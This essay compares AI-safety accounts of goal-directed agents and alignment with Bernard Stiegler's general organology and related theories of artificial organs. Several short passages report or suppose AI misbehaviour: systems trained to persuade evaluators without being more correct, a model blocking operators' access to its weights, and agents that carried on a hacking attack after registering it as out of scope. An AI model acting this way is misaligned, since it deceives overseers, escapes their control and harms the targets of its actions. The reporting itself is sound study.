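# General organology: treating AI as an organ of society instead of a goal-directed agent

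## The agent picture of AI and Bernard Stiegler's alternative

General organology is a theory of how human bodies, tools and institutions form and change one another. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) developed it from the early 2000s onward in books about media, consumer culture and digital technology. He regarded technical objects as organs outside the body that people come to depend on, much as they depend on a hand or an eye, and that change those people and their societies. In this view, a language model belongs to the same family as writing and the printing press, and the interesting facts about it are which skills people lose, which they learn instead, and which institutions have to change.

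Most AI safety research treats an AI system as an agent, a thing with goals, and examines whether those goals are the ones people meant it to have. The agent and organ pictures can both apply to the same system, which could have dangerous goals of its own and also wear away the skills of the people who use it. But each picture makes some problems easy to see and others hard, and they lead to quite different advice.

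### What it means for a machine to have a goal

It does no harm to say loosely that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees, but researchers who worry that an AI system might pursue something nobody asked for need a stricter notion of a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes its notion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict what it does. In this sense, a *goal-directed agent* is a system whose behaviour is best predicted by supposing that it selects actions to bring about certain outcomes.

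Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or to the right with equal probability. They build a family of models of mouse behaviour, one for each success rate from always missing the cheese to always getting it, and make each model as random as that success rate allows. Then they ask how much better the best-fitting model predicts the real mouse than a coin toss would:

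$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D\mid S)-\log \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here *S* is the side the cheese is on, *D* is the mouse's move, π is how the mouse behaves, and π′ ranges over the models for the goal *U*. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero for a mouse that moves at random, 0.19 for one that heads for the cheese eight times in ten, and 0.69, the maximum with two options, for one that always heads for it. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, which is the same for always fleeing as for always approaching.

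*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a system achieves on a task with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0. Because the score measures effort rather than success, a clumsy system that builds a mediocre tower can still score 1 if it used all the ability it had.

The term *optimizer* is narrower than "goal-directed system". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves it for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a mouse that turned toward the smell of cheese by reflex could be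 fully goal-directed without being an optimizer. The difference matters most when conditions change. A reflex may misfire in an unfamiliar maze, whereas Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to keep working toward its internal objective, whatever that turns out to be.

### Alignment and misalignment

*Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour fit people's intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern, which predates the term, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People have never fully agreed on what a system should be aligned with. Großmann repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning it with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and a system that satisfies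 one of these may not satisfy the others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a system as misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two parts. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the programmers want and the objective they train the system on. *Inner alignment* is the match between that training objective and the objective, if any, that the trained system ends up with.

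Experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give a feel for both. In one, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct, which is a fault in the objective. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had rewarded the wrong thing there; the agent had drawn the wrong lesson. (Whether that agent ran an internal search, as a strict inner alignment failure requires, is a separate matter.)

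Each of these definitions applies to a single system, whether it scores the system's policy, compares its objective with another, or looks for a propensity in it. The unit of analysis in the agent picture is therefore the individual system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes alignment as typically framed as a property of individual systems. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) criticizes the dominant approach to AI more broadly for treating the individual agent as the basic unit of inquiry, which leaves institutions and communities mostly out of view. This criticism is somewhat too strong, because alignment researchers also study conflict and collusion among many agents, though the groups they study are still made up of agents.

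The assumption of a single system is partly built into the mathematics. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add a second mouse to the grid and let each mouse choose its move in light of the other's. The causal diagram then contains loops, and working out what either mouse is after quickly becomes intractable. More basically, they argue that the modeller's choice of options determines whether the mouse counts as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a formal model and a system, and is not an objective measure. That seems right, but it is an objection to the measurement more than to the worry about AI agents. If a model blocks its operators' access to its weights, the operators have a problem whatever the model "really" wanted.

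### The product called an AI agent

Companies use the term *AI agent* in a different sense, for a product in which a model plans and acts through tools over many steps. *Agentic Software* (2026) defines it as a large language model combined with a set of tools it can run (such as a code interpreter or a database), a memory, and a planning mechanism that breaks a user's request into actions. The model picks an action based on the current state and the memory, the software carries it out, and the result becomes the new state, from which the model picks its next action. The sequence of steps is therefore set while the program runs, whereas in conventional software a programmer writes it beforehand.

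Having all four parts doesn't settle whether such a product is a goal-directed agent. The mouse has none of them and can still get the maximum score for goal-directedness, while a product that had all four but clicked at random would score zero. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers design AI agents to pursue goals. Users often type these goals in as ordinary sentences, but the goal a user types can differ from the goal that best predicts what the product does, and much of the worry about misalignment is about that difference.

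### Stiegler's route to the question

Stiegler came to philosophy in prison. He had dropped out of school, left the French Communist Party in 1976 and run a jazz bar in Toulouse. After the bar closed he robbed banks, and he was imprisoned from 1978 to 1983. A philosopher named Gray recounts in the South African Sunday Times that the philosopher Gérard Granel, a regular at the bar, taught him by correspondence and steered him toward Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction. Derrida supervised his doctorate. Stiegler published the first volume of his main work, *Technics and Time*, in 1994. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that argued for a different cultural and industrial policy, and in 2006 he set up the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou in Paris to study and build digital tools. He died in August 2020.

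Stiegler's years in prison are relevant to his theory. In an obituary for *Radical Philosophy*, Moore (2020) reports his recollection that prisoners lose their inner world along with the outside one and have to rebuild a self from scratch. Stiegler rebuilt his by reading and writing. Petit (2021) quotes him on the private environment of written memory he made in his cell, which became his philosophy over the years. Petit interprets this as Stiegler's discovery that his inner life existed outside him, on paper.

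Stiegler starts from the claim that humans have no complete nature apart from their tools. The subtitle of the 1994 volume, *The Fault of Epimetheus*, refers to a Greek myth in which the titan Epimetheus gives fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and craft for them. In philosophical terms, Crogan writes in *Bernard Stiegler*, the human being can never be made complete and is always supplemented by technical prostheses. According to Ross (2020), in *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1*, Stiegler thought philosophers had suppressed this fact ever since they separated knowledge (*epistēmē*) from skill (*tekhnē*).

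Stiegler drew on the palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who had argued that the human brain and nervous system evolved through the making of tools, and that with tools people began to put memory outside the body. A flint keeps something of the gesture that shaped it, which the next generation can pick up. Stiegler also took from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon the idea that technical objects belong to lineages, in which they develop over time into more stable and integrated forms. Gorny and Radman (2022), in *The Epiphylogenetic Turn and Architecture*, sum up this combination with Stiegler's line that the "what" invents the "who". They add that this isn't technological determinism, since people and their organised surroundings make each other.

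Even if we accept that tool use shaped the brain over a very long time, it doesn't follow that a chatbot will reshape anyone over five years, so Stiegler's claim about the present needs current evidence.

### Remedy and poison

Stiegler's word for the double character of tools is *pharmakon*. *A Media-Theoretical Armamentarium* (Wark and Soncul, 2023) notes that in ancient Greek the word could mean remedy or poison, depending on the context. In Plato's *Phaedrus* the question is whether writing helps memory or ruins it. Derrida took up the word in his 1972 essay "Plato's Pharmacy", which Chatonsky's *Les deux pharmakon / The Two Pharmakon* names as the source that Stiegler reworked. Derrida argued that one cannot decide between the two meanings. In The Montreal Review's *Bernard Stiegler*, Stiegler objects that Derrida has nothing positive to say about the pharmakon, when "the decisive question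 is how to transform a poison into a remedy", and he asks that question of every artefact, not only of writing.

So Stiegler does not think technologies can be sorted into safe and dangerous ones. The same calculator that frees an engineer for harder problems can leave a pupil unable to multiply, and the outcome depends largely on how a school or profession teaches people to use it. This view risks being empty, because if every technology is both remedy and poison, we learn nothing about a particular one by calling it both, and have to study particular cases instead.

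The Greek word pharmakon also meant scapegoat. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary* draws on this sense: a pharmakon can be blamed for the carelessness of people who never learned to make it curative. The same criticism can be made of anyone who blames "the algorithm".

Stiegler died more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is mostly other people who have applied his theory to today's language models. They include the philosophers Anne Alombert and Yuk Hui, who was Stiegler's doctoral student, and Daniel Ross, who translated many of Stiegler's books into English. The theoretical biologist Maël Montévil works on the theory's biological side, and Vincent Puig runs IRI.

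### Where the pictures part

A recommender is software that picks the next song or video. MacDermott and colleagues mention the suspicion that such a system is trying to change its users' preferences, and they extend their measure to cases like this, where the objective is unknown. They would test how well some goal predicts the recommender's choices. Gray, writing about music recommendations, follows Stiegler in asking what is being automated and what the automation does to the memory that people share. A listener who gives up choosing has changed, whether or not the software aimed at that change. The unit of study here is the whole arrangement of listener, software, company and musical culture, and one could study it without settling whether the software has a goal.

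The two pictures also differ on what counts as harm. Großmann argues that a bad outcome can't by itself show that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can do damage by accident or through effects elsewhere. Suppose a diagnostic tool does just what its developers and the doctors want, but after some months the doctors find fewer tumours without it than they used to. The tool isn't misaligned, but for Stiegler this loss of knowledge is the central kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does cover such cases, but under risks to human autonomy rather than misalignment. Stiegler's picture has a blind spot that is at least as bad. Großmann also cites the 2026 hacking of the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents registered that the attack was outside their intended scope and carried on. An investigator who asked only what skills people were losing would have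 missed what was urgent about it.

This stems from a disagreement about how stable human intentions and values are. To call a system aligned, one needs intentions or values that stay fixed long enough to compare it with. If Stiegler is right, tools help to form what people want and know, so an AI system helps to change the standard it is measured against. Großmann reaches a similar point from within the alignment literature, using the term "performative target shift" for the possibility that an AI system's actions may change the values by which people later judge it. An alignment researcher can treat that as one more difficulty in specifying the target, whereas Stiegler sees it as normal for any creature that depends on tools.

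The two views also differ on who should act. If the problem is a goal inside a machine, the people who can address it are those who train, test and monitor the machine, along with governments that can make them do so properly or stop. Schools and hospitals can limit what the system has access to, but they can't change its goal. If the problem is a skill that nobody practises any more, changing the model's objective won't bring the skill back, and schools and hospitals are the ones that need to act.

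## Bodies, tools and institutions as three kinds of organ

Organology is an old name for the study of musical instruments. Stiegler borrowed the word when he ran IRCAM, the institute for acoustic and musical research at the Centre Pompidou. He told The Montreal Review that he wanted a common ground on which biologists, historians and engineers could study music. He first treated instruments and scores as organs, then radio sets and hi-fis, and eventually everything people do, which is why he called his organology "general".

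An early written sketch of general organology appears in *De la misère symbolique* (2013), a one-volume edition of two books from 2004 and 2005. Stiegler starts from two ways of studying the senses. Psychophysiologists study the sense organs, which seem stable, while art historians study artworks and other artefacts, which never stop changing. He thinks the stability is an illusion, because a sense organ keeps losing functions and gaining new ones as the artefacts around it change. He proposes a joint history of bodies, artefacts and social organisations, but says he is only sketching the preliminaries.

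Stiegler's organology had a political motive. On 21 April 2002 the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the second round of the French presidential election, and Stiegler writes that it struck him the next day that he shared no aesthetic experience with Le Pen's voters. He blames marketing, which in his view conditions people's senses and leaves them no part in making the songs, images and ideas they live with. This is a thin explanation of an election, but the organology doesn't depend on it.

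### What counts as an organ

A *somatic organ* is an organ of the living body, including the brain and its trained capacities. A *technical organ* is an artefact on which human capacities depend, such as a flint or a language model. Stiegler also counts works of art as technical organs. A *social organ* is an institution or organised practice, such as a school, a court or a profession. Playing the piano takes all three: the pianist's hands and ear, the instrument and its score, and the conservatoire where pianists train.

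It would be natural to think that people came first, then invented tools, and finally set up institutions to manage the tools. Stiegler denies that there is any such order. None of the three exists first and then enters into relations with the others, because each takes shape through the others. Ars Industrialis calls this relation *transductive*, Simondon's word for a relation that forms the things it connects. A hand that can play fast octaves comes from years at the piano with a teacher. Piano makers build for hands like that, and a conservatoire would have nothing to teach without the hands and the pianos. Stiegler, in *For a Neganthropology*, describes whole societies in the same spirit, as "producing a collective individuation founded on artificial organs". (Individuation is Simondon's term for the process by which something becomes the particular thing it is.)

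The claim that bodies, tools and institutions form one another is much more plausible about what organs can do than about their anatomy, since a baby has fingers whether or not anyone has invented the piano. This mutual formation doesn't have to be a vicious circle, because each child learns from instruments and teachers that earlier people left behind, and leaves slightly different ones to the next generation.

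Ars Industrialis makes the stronger claim that a variation in one kind of organ *always* involves variation in the other two. This is hard to believe for a minor invention such as a new paper clip. The rest of the theory requires only the weaker claim that bodies and institutions change when people come to depend on a new technical organ.

### Kapp, Canguilhem and Simondon

The German writer Ernst Kapp proposed in 1877 that tools are projections of the body. Fiant explains Kapp's reasoning in *Canguilhem and the Machine Metaphor in Life Sciences*. People can only give what they already have, so the things they make reproduce the forms and movements of their own organs. The hammer, for instance, reproduces the striking movement of the arm and fist. Kapp therefore explains tools by the body, which he takes to be already formed.

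In *Machine and Organism* (1992), first published in French in 1952, the philosopher Georges Canguilhem accepts that hammers and levers extend the body, but he finds no organ that fire prolongs and no bodily movement that the wheel extends. He proposes more broadly that "machines can be considered as organs of the human species", and that building them is as organic an activity as the flowering of trees. People built machines long before they understood physics, and he traces the steam engine back to the old practical problem of pumping water out of mines. He objects that philosophers had spent centuries explaining organisms as machines but had hardly tried to develop an "organology" that would understand machines through organisms.

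Canguilhem also cites the sociologist Georges Friedmann's account of how Frederick Taylor and other engineers measured factory workers' movements to eliminate the useless ones. Some movements the job didn't need turned out to be necessary to the body, and engineers eventually had to start adapting machines to workers. This is already close to Stiegler's subject, because a technical arrangement and a body had to be fitted to each other and the first attempt went badly.

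Canguilhem does not think organs and machines are alike in every way. He observes that an organ can take on a job it never had, whereas a machine has a narrow purpose and cannot stand in for another machine. In one experiment, a biologist moved a rabbit's placenta out of the uterus, and it attached itself to the intestine and came to term there. A language model does not fit this contrast well, because it can both translate letters and write code.

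Simondon studied machines themselves in his secondary thesis of 1958, *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, which Canguilhem supervised (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023, in *Dossier Simondon*). In 1962 Simondon organised a colloquium on information at Royaumont, where he introduced Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whom alignment researchers now quote.

Stiegler borrowed a good deal from Simondon, but Simondon's work fits awkwardly with general organology. Lamy Rested (2023) argues that general organology still explains technical objects as organs projected outward, and that it rests on a distinction between the organic and the inorganic. Simondon blurs this distinction and hints at a "technical life", an idea he never developed.

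Stiegler's main change was to make the influence run in both directions. For Kapp the arm explains the hammer, whereas for Stiegler years of hammering also explain the arm. He treated institutions as organs in their own right, which gave him a way to ask why the same device does well in one place and badly in another. He also put loss at the centre of the theory, because people who rely on an organ outside the body may let the corresponding ability inside it weaken. (He later called the production of such outside organs *exosomatization*, after the biologist Alfred Lotka.)

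### How a new technical organ changes people and institutions

Alphabetic writing is a good example of the process because we know much of how it turned out. The process begins when a new technical organ appears. People make written texts in order to remember things. Tools such as a flint, or the mason's shovel and dung fork that Stiegler once used, also carry a memory of gestures, although nobody made them for that purpose. Stiegler calls memory kept in either kind of object *tertiary retention*.

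Alphabetic writing also breaks speech, a continuous stream of sound, into a couple of dozen letters. Stiegler calls this *grammatization*, the breaking of a continuous activity into discrete units that people can store and reproduce. He took the term from Sylvain Auroux, a historian of linguistics who had used it for the making of grammars and dictionaries. Once a sentence is written down, someone who never met the speaker can repeat it exactly and compare it with what she wrote last year.

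Ars Industrialis extends the idea to the craftsman's gestures, which a machine tool reproduces without the craftsman, and to social relations, which social networks turn into data. Open!'s *Interobjectivity and Transindividuation* extends it further, to perception and the structure of living things. Used this broadly, the word covers nearly any measurement or digitization and becomes less useful. It is most useful for identifying the point at which an activity can continue without the people who knew how to do it.

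Stiegler uses the term *disadjustment* for the state in which technical organs change faster than bodies and institutions can adapt. The idea comes from Bertrand Gille, a historian of technology. Ars Industrialis summarizes Gille as saying that the technical system has changed ever faster than before since the industrial revolution, so the main job of government becomes managing the misfit between the technical system and the social system. Stiegler added the body to these two systems.

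In the case of writing, the bodily organ is the reading brain, which takes children years of training to develop. Stiegler cites Maryanne Wolf, whose *Proust and the Squid* compares readers of the Latin alphabet, Chinese and Japanese. His interviewers take her research to suggest that the three groups have "almost different brains". That is probably too strong, since all three learn to connect marks with a language they already speak, but Stiegler's argument requires only that learning to read changes the brain.

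On the social side, Stiegler thinks writing down the law opened a public space in which citizens could argue about it. Jurists and clergy gained power because they decided which texts and procedures counted as correct. Schools produced readers, who wrote more texts for schools to teach. It makes little sense to ask whether the reader, the text or the school took its present form first.

*De la misère symbolique* describes the history of human sensibility as a series of disadjustments, so the current one is not unusual in itself, but Stiegler thinks its speed is new. He says alcohol took centuries to spread through America, while an app can be out of date within months. Ars Industrialis adds that technical services run for profit have been replacing the institutions that might have done the adjusting.

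The misfit can lead to *proletarianization*, the loss of knowledge by people whose know-how has passed into a machine or procedure. Stiegler's use of the term doesn't require poverty, so it would include a well-paid manager who follows software's recommendations without being able to judge them. *The Epiphylogenetic Turn and Architecture* lists three kinds of knowledge he thought were disappearing: how to do things, how to live, and how to theorize.

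Memory is the obvious candidate for an ability that writing has weakened. Stiegler's interviewers recall that their grandparents' generation knew dozens of poems by heart. Most people would accept that loss in exchange for libraries. Stiegler advises keeping older practices going alongside newer ones, without assuming the older ones are better.

A new form of *care* may then develop. Care, which Stiegler also calls "therapeutics", is the practices and institutions through which a group learns to use a pharmakon well. He contrasts adopting a pharmakon with adapting to it, using morphine as the example. Someone with experience takes the right dose for a short time, while someone who merely adapts to the drug may become addicted. He also borrows an example from the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who thought that a small child's attachment to a teddy bear is a necessary addiction. A good-enough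 mother can tell when the child should leave the bear behind, and Stiegler says that she is practising pharmacology. Puig (2021), in *Itinéraire en organologie*, puts taking care of the organs first in his summary of Stiegler's proposal, and Crogan (2023), in *Dis-automation*, looks for signs of such care among artists and makers on an automation fellowship in 2019–2020.

A group can have a practice of care that many of its members would like to escape. Parents once warned their children against getting lost in books, and priests told people what they must not read. Both were ways of managing a pharmakon. The Open! text describes how the proper treatment of the Bible and other books became a subject of religious conflict.

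Care can also mean refusing a technology. Ars Industrialis says that some pharmaka may be too toxic for a society to adopt, and raises nuclear power as a possible example. Stiegler told The Montreal Review that no pharmakon is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb. Only the first position gives a government a reason to consider a ban, but the two are compatible, because a society may be unable to live with something that is not bad in itself.

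### A hospital that automates its notes

Suppose a hospital buys software that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The new technical organ is the microphone, language model and patient record together. Grammatization had started before the software arrived, because the record already had boxes for symptoms, medication and diagnosis codes. The software takes it further by transcribing the entire conversation and sorting the text into those boxes. There is no box for a patient's hesitation before she answers a question about drinking, so the notes will omit it unless the doctor adds it.

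The doctors' habits fit badly with the software. A doctor who has written notes for twenty years listens with the note in mind and asks questions to fill gaps in it. She often decides which of the patient's complaints matters most while she is typing. The software lets her look at the patient instead of the screen, which may be a gain, but she now reads a summary she would once have written herself.

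The institutions also fit badly with the software. A court may treat the note as the doctor's own account of what she saw, and a medical school may use students' notes to judge how well they reason. Both will have to work out what a note is evidence of when software has drafted it.

Some knowledge may then disappear. The experienced doctor could get out of practice at summarizing a case, and a trainee might never learn to do it. The trainee's gap is harder to notice because she has no earlier performance to compare with. The doctors may also lose nothing they need, since much note-writing is clerical work. The theory gives no way to tell in advance how much of their reasoning depended on writing the notes.

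A practice of care here would consist of ordinary routines. Trainees might write their own note before opening the software's draft, and a senior doctor might review the differences with them once a week. The record could show which sentences the software wrote. But if the hospital filled the saved minutes with extra appointments, there would be no time for these routines, and the doctors would adapt to the software without adopting it. If the software invents a symptom, that is an ordinary fault, which the supplier should fix whether or not one accepts Stiegler's theory.

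### Why an organ is not a neutral tool

Stiegler rejects the idea that technology is neutral, which usually means that it serves whatever ends its users bring to it. He does say that whether a pharmakon is toxic depends on the situation, but he also thinks that using a technology changes people's aims. If it left their aims unchanged, good intentions and competent use would be enough to prevent harm. *Critique de la raison technique*, an introduction to his thought, explains his reasoning. We still think of technology as a means of serving people and their culture, but since the industrial revolution it has also been transforming them.

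In the Montreal Review interview, Stiegler says that "tool" refers to an object and "pharmakon" to a relationship. A hammer may be just a device to an unskilled labourer, but years of working with one change a mason's body and mind. Stiegler's favourite example is the pianist Arturo Benedetti Michelangeli, who was to play Debussy live on the radio from the Salle Pleyel in Paris in 1979. Michelangeli sat down, stayed silent for a minute or two, said "My piano is cold" and walked out. The journalists called him a diva, and they may have been right, but Stiegler concluded that the piano was part of Michelangeli.

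After a year, the hospital's managers will want to ask the doctors whether the software writes good notes. By then the doctors will have read thousands of its notes, which will have partly shaped their idea of a good one. The survey is still worth doing, but the managers would learn more if they had also asked the doctors, before introducing the software, what a note should contain and kept the answers.

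The word "organ" doesn't promise that a thing is safe or under control, either. Organs of the body fail, and some grow tumours.

### What the theory predicts and what it only describes

Stiegler's theory implies some testable predictions. When a machine takes over an activity, the people who used to do it should lose the skill unless an institution keeps them practising. The same software should therefore have different effects in hospitals with different routines. And when new devices arrive more quickly, fewer groups should form a practice of care around one device before the next appears.

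A researcher could test the first two expectations by comparing trainees at a hospital that runs the weekly exercise with trainees at one that doesn't. If both groups summarized cases as well as trainees did before the software came, that would count against the theory. If both got worse by the same amount, the skill loss would be real, but Stiegler's confidence in that practice of care would look misplaced.

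Other parts of the theory describe changes but don't predict them. One can find a disadjustment after almost any invention if one looks long enough, but identifying one doesn't tell us which skill people will lose, how quickly, or whether the gains will outweigh the loss. A Greek of Plato's time could not have foreseen from the theory that relying on writing instead of memory would turn out well.

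Stiegler largely accepts this. He compares judging pharmaka to casuistry, the Jesuit practice of settling hard questions case by case, and says that no general framework gives ready-made answers. He does offer two criteria for telling whether people can turn a poison into a remedy. One is expert knowledge, such as a doctor has of a drug. The other is the everyday know-how of people who cook or bring up children, which here would mean listening to the ward nurses as well as the software's engineers. He also concedes that the long-term effects of new organs are often clear only in hindsight, and the hospital has to decide before then. The theory does at least give it a reason to watch its trainees more closely than its senior doctors, since trainees could miss out on the most and have the least experience to help them notice.

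## Organs outside the body, from Lotka's biology to digital automation

Stiegler's term *exosomatization*, meaning the production of organs outside the body, goes back to the work of Alfred Lotka, who wanted to describe living things with the mathematics of physics. In *Elements of Physical Biology*, Lotka (1925) treats an animal's equipment for sensing and acting mainly as a device for capturing energy. The animal's *receptors*, such as eyes and ears, detect its surroundings. Its *effectors*, such as legs and claws, act on those surroundings, and its *adjusters* determine what it does. In people, the adjusters include instincts, tastes and moral principles.

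People have added artificial receptors and effectors to the ones they were born with. Lotka counts a microscope or a printing press as part of the equipment by which the species lives, and he thinks a person and these aids evolve as one unit. In a 1945 paper, which David Berry (2016) quotes in *Infrasomatization*, Lotka proposed the name *exosomatic evolution* for this process. It achieves what changes in anatomy used to achieve over many generations, but far faster.

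Lotka reckons that the eye took many millions of years to evolve. About six centuries separate the first crude spectacles from a method of 1912 that made the track of an electron visible, and over that time, by his figures, people multiplied the power of sight two hundred billion times. (This is generous, since what the eye sees is the track and not the electron.)

Unlike natural organs, artificial ones can also outlast their owners and be shared. Each generation can inherit equipment such as microscopes and add to it. Lotka writes that a patient whose doctor examines a sample under a microscope is in effect hiring a pair of high-power eyes, and that a caller who puts a nickel in a public telephone is hiring an ear several miles away.

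### What natural selection leaves out

Lotka thought that selection still acts on exosomatic evolution to some extent. He credited David Hume with seeing in the eighteenth century that people improve tools by trial and error, keeping what works. He also pointed out that the American railways grew along the same S-shaped curve as many animal populations. But he worried that people's motives were not keeping up with their tools.

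Lotka argues that modern industry has joined people into a single working whole. A stenographer's typed pages, for example, would not keep anyone alive by themselves. Yet each person still acts mostly for private gain. Bees divide their labour by instinct, but a hive has only a few kinds of task, whereas the list of American occupations filled more than ten closely printed pages. People use bargains instead. When Smith swaps bread for Jones's beef, both gain, and the community usually gains a little too, though neither was thinking of the community. Lotka suspects that people still lose a good deal by working against each other for private gain, and that a better system might evolve.

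He had a mathematical version of the problem. Let *r* be the rate at which the species grows, let each *U* with the subscript *j* be something that people's efforts maintain, such as their food supply or shelter, and let Ω be a person's total pleasure. People who simply pursue pleasure will divide their efforts in the way that is best for the growth of the species only if, for every *j*,

$$\frac{\partial \Omega}{\partial U_j}=c\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial U_j}$$

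where *c* is the same constant throughout. In words, the enjoyment people get from a little more of each thing has to be in proportion to what a little more of it does for the species. Lotka calls a departure from this an "error of valuation" and derives its effect on growth.

The equation suggests why new inventions could cause trouble, though he doesn't apply it to them. A taste for sweetness that helped people when honey was rare serves them badly when they can buy chocolate from a machine. Selection might eventually correct the taste, but much more slowly than new machines appear.

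So people would have to guide exosomatic evolution deliberately, and Lotka hoped that those with a scientific outlook and an interest in ethics would organise to do it. This is the weakest part of his case. He says little about who would choose these people or what would happen if they were wrong. His equation can show that people's tastes no longer suit their tools, but it can't be used to decide which tools they should want. It also measures success by the growth of the species, which few people would now accept as the aim of technology policy.

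### Who owns the organs

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen took up Lotka's distinction in the 1970s. He called the legs, claws and wings that an animal has from birth *endosomatic* instruments, and the things people make, starting with the club, *exosomatic* instruments. Exosomatic instruments let people fly without wings and swim underwater without gills.

Unlike a biological organ, a club has to be made from material that someone finds, and the group then has to settle who gets to use it. Producing exosomatic organs uses up concentrated resources and leaves waste, so people come to depend on mines, forests and oil wells. Settling who gets to use the organs requires institutions. As Mayumi (2009) summarises the theory, markets, money, credit and enterprises of all sorts emerged in response to the growth of exosomatic organs. This can't be a full explanation, since societies with much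 the same tools have had very different laws of property and credit, but it fairly explains why any society with many tools needs some such laws.

Georgescu-Roegen concluded that social conflict would last as long as people depended on producing and distributing these organs on a large scale. Because exosomatic organs are separate from the body, one party can control what another needs in order to work at all, as when a landowner owns the ploughs that a whole village depends on. Other animals hardly have this kind of conflict, though they do fight over things such as territory and mates.

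Lotka had seen most of this in 1925. He wrote that a worker who accepts forty dollars a week is really paying his employer an undetermined amount for the use of the machines. He thought shared machines had turned society into "one huge multiple Siamese Twin" in which some people owned parts of other people's bodies, and he called this a refined form of slavery. He thought it was unavoidable to some degree, and that the purpose of property law was to distribute that ownership in the way best for everyone. Georgescu-Roegen was more pessimistic, but both men thought the problem was who controls the organs, not the organs themselves.

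### What Stiegler added

Unlike Lotka and Georgescu-Roegen, the philosopher Karl Popper emphasized that some artificial organs store thoughts. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that instead of growing better memories and brains, people grow paper, pens, printing presses and libraries. He regarded this as the basis of rational criticism, because a claim has to exist outside the head of the person who made it before others can examine it and find any mistakes.

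Stiegler claims more broadly that every artefact carries memory and helps form the people who inherit it, which makes Lotka's problem harder. Lotka could treat tastes as already fixed by selection, and new tools might then fail to suit them. If tools also change tastes, people can't decide which tools to keep just by consulting what they want.

Exosomatic organs also come without instincts for using them. A young swallow doesn't need a flying school, but a trainee doctor has to learn what a patient record is for, and somebody has to know it well enough to teach her. For Stiegler, choosing among artificial organs therefore takes knowledge, to judge what they do to people, and law, to permit some uses and forbid others. It also takes an economy that pays for the organs worth having. (He describes all three as ways of resisting entropy, by which he means the loss of order and diversity in knowledge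 and social life as well as in nature.)

In a 2015 article that *Infrasomatization* excerpts at length, Stiegler traces the idea of artificial organs back to Marx and Engels, and before them to Herder. He thinks it is new for exosomatization to be "directly and deliberately produced by the market", which chooses organs for their profitability at best and for short-term speculation at worst. This is an exaggeration if applied to all technology, since drug regulators can keep profitable medicines off the market and governments fund research that no investor would. It is more accurate for consumer software, which companies can usually release without first asking anyone to judge its effects.

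### Platforms, firms and cities

Stiegler applied the term to digital platforms because they combine stored memory with automatic calculation. A platform records what its users do, predicts what they will do next, and changes what they see accordingly. It then records their reactions too. He called a society that runs largely on such loops an *automatic society*. The worry is that calculation may replace the discussion through which people would otherwise decide what to do.

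Stiegler could have made more of Lotka's scheme, which divides adjusters into internal ones, which distribute a single creature's efforts among its activities, and external ones, which distribute work among the members of a group. Lotka's main example of an external adjuster in human life is the bargain between Smith and Jones. A food-delivery platform does the same job with software. It assigns each order to a courier and sets the fee, and the couriers may never bargain with anyone. The platform has thus taken over part of the adjusting, which Lotka thought was lagging behind everything else, rather than only improving on the eye or the arm.

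Stiegler and his co-writers in his last years also applied the idea to groups. They call a person together with her artificial organs a *simple exorganism*, and a group that lives by shared organs and rules, such as a firm or a city, a *complex exorganism*. The largest platforms are complex exorganisms that span the planet. A firm in this sense consists of its staff together with its machines, records and procedures. Someone who joins it gains abilities she would not have alone, and may lose them as soon as she leaves.

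This is why Stiegler cared so much about cities. A city has schools, courts and hospitals as well as businesses, so its inhabitants could in principle judge a new technology by something besides its profits. When a platform reorganises the city's taxis or short-term lets, that judgement may come too late to affect the outcome.

### Berry's infrastructure beneath the organs

Berry, a theorist of digital media, thinks the terms endosomatic and exosomatic leave something out, so he adds a third, *infrasomatization*, from the Latin *infra*, "below". It means creating infrastructures that set the conditions under which people can know and do other things. Berry regards phones and similar devices, which people hold and use like ordinary exosomatic organs, as increasingly just gateways to very large systems that their users never see. These systems consist of cables, data centres, software layers,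 shared standards and interfaces.

He wants to capture how this infrastructure shapes the way people put their thoughts into external form in the first place. People can write whatever they like in a notebook, but an interface can rearrange itself while someone is using it, based on what it has recorded about her, and she may not notice that it has computed anything. The infrastructure is also hard to replace once institutions rely on it. A hospital can change its brand of pen in a week, but if its records, appointments and note-drafting software all run on one company's system, replacing that system would take several years.

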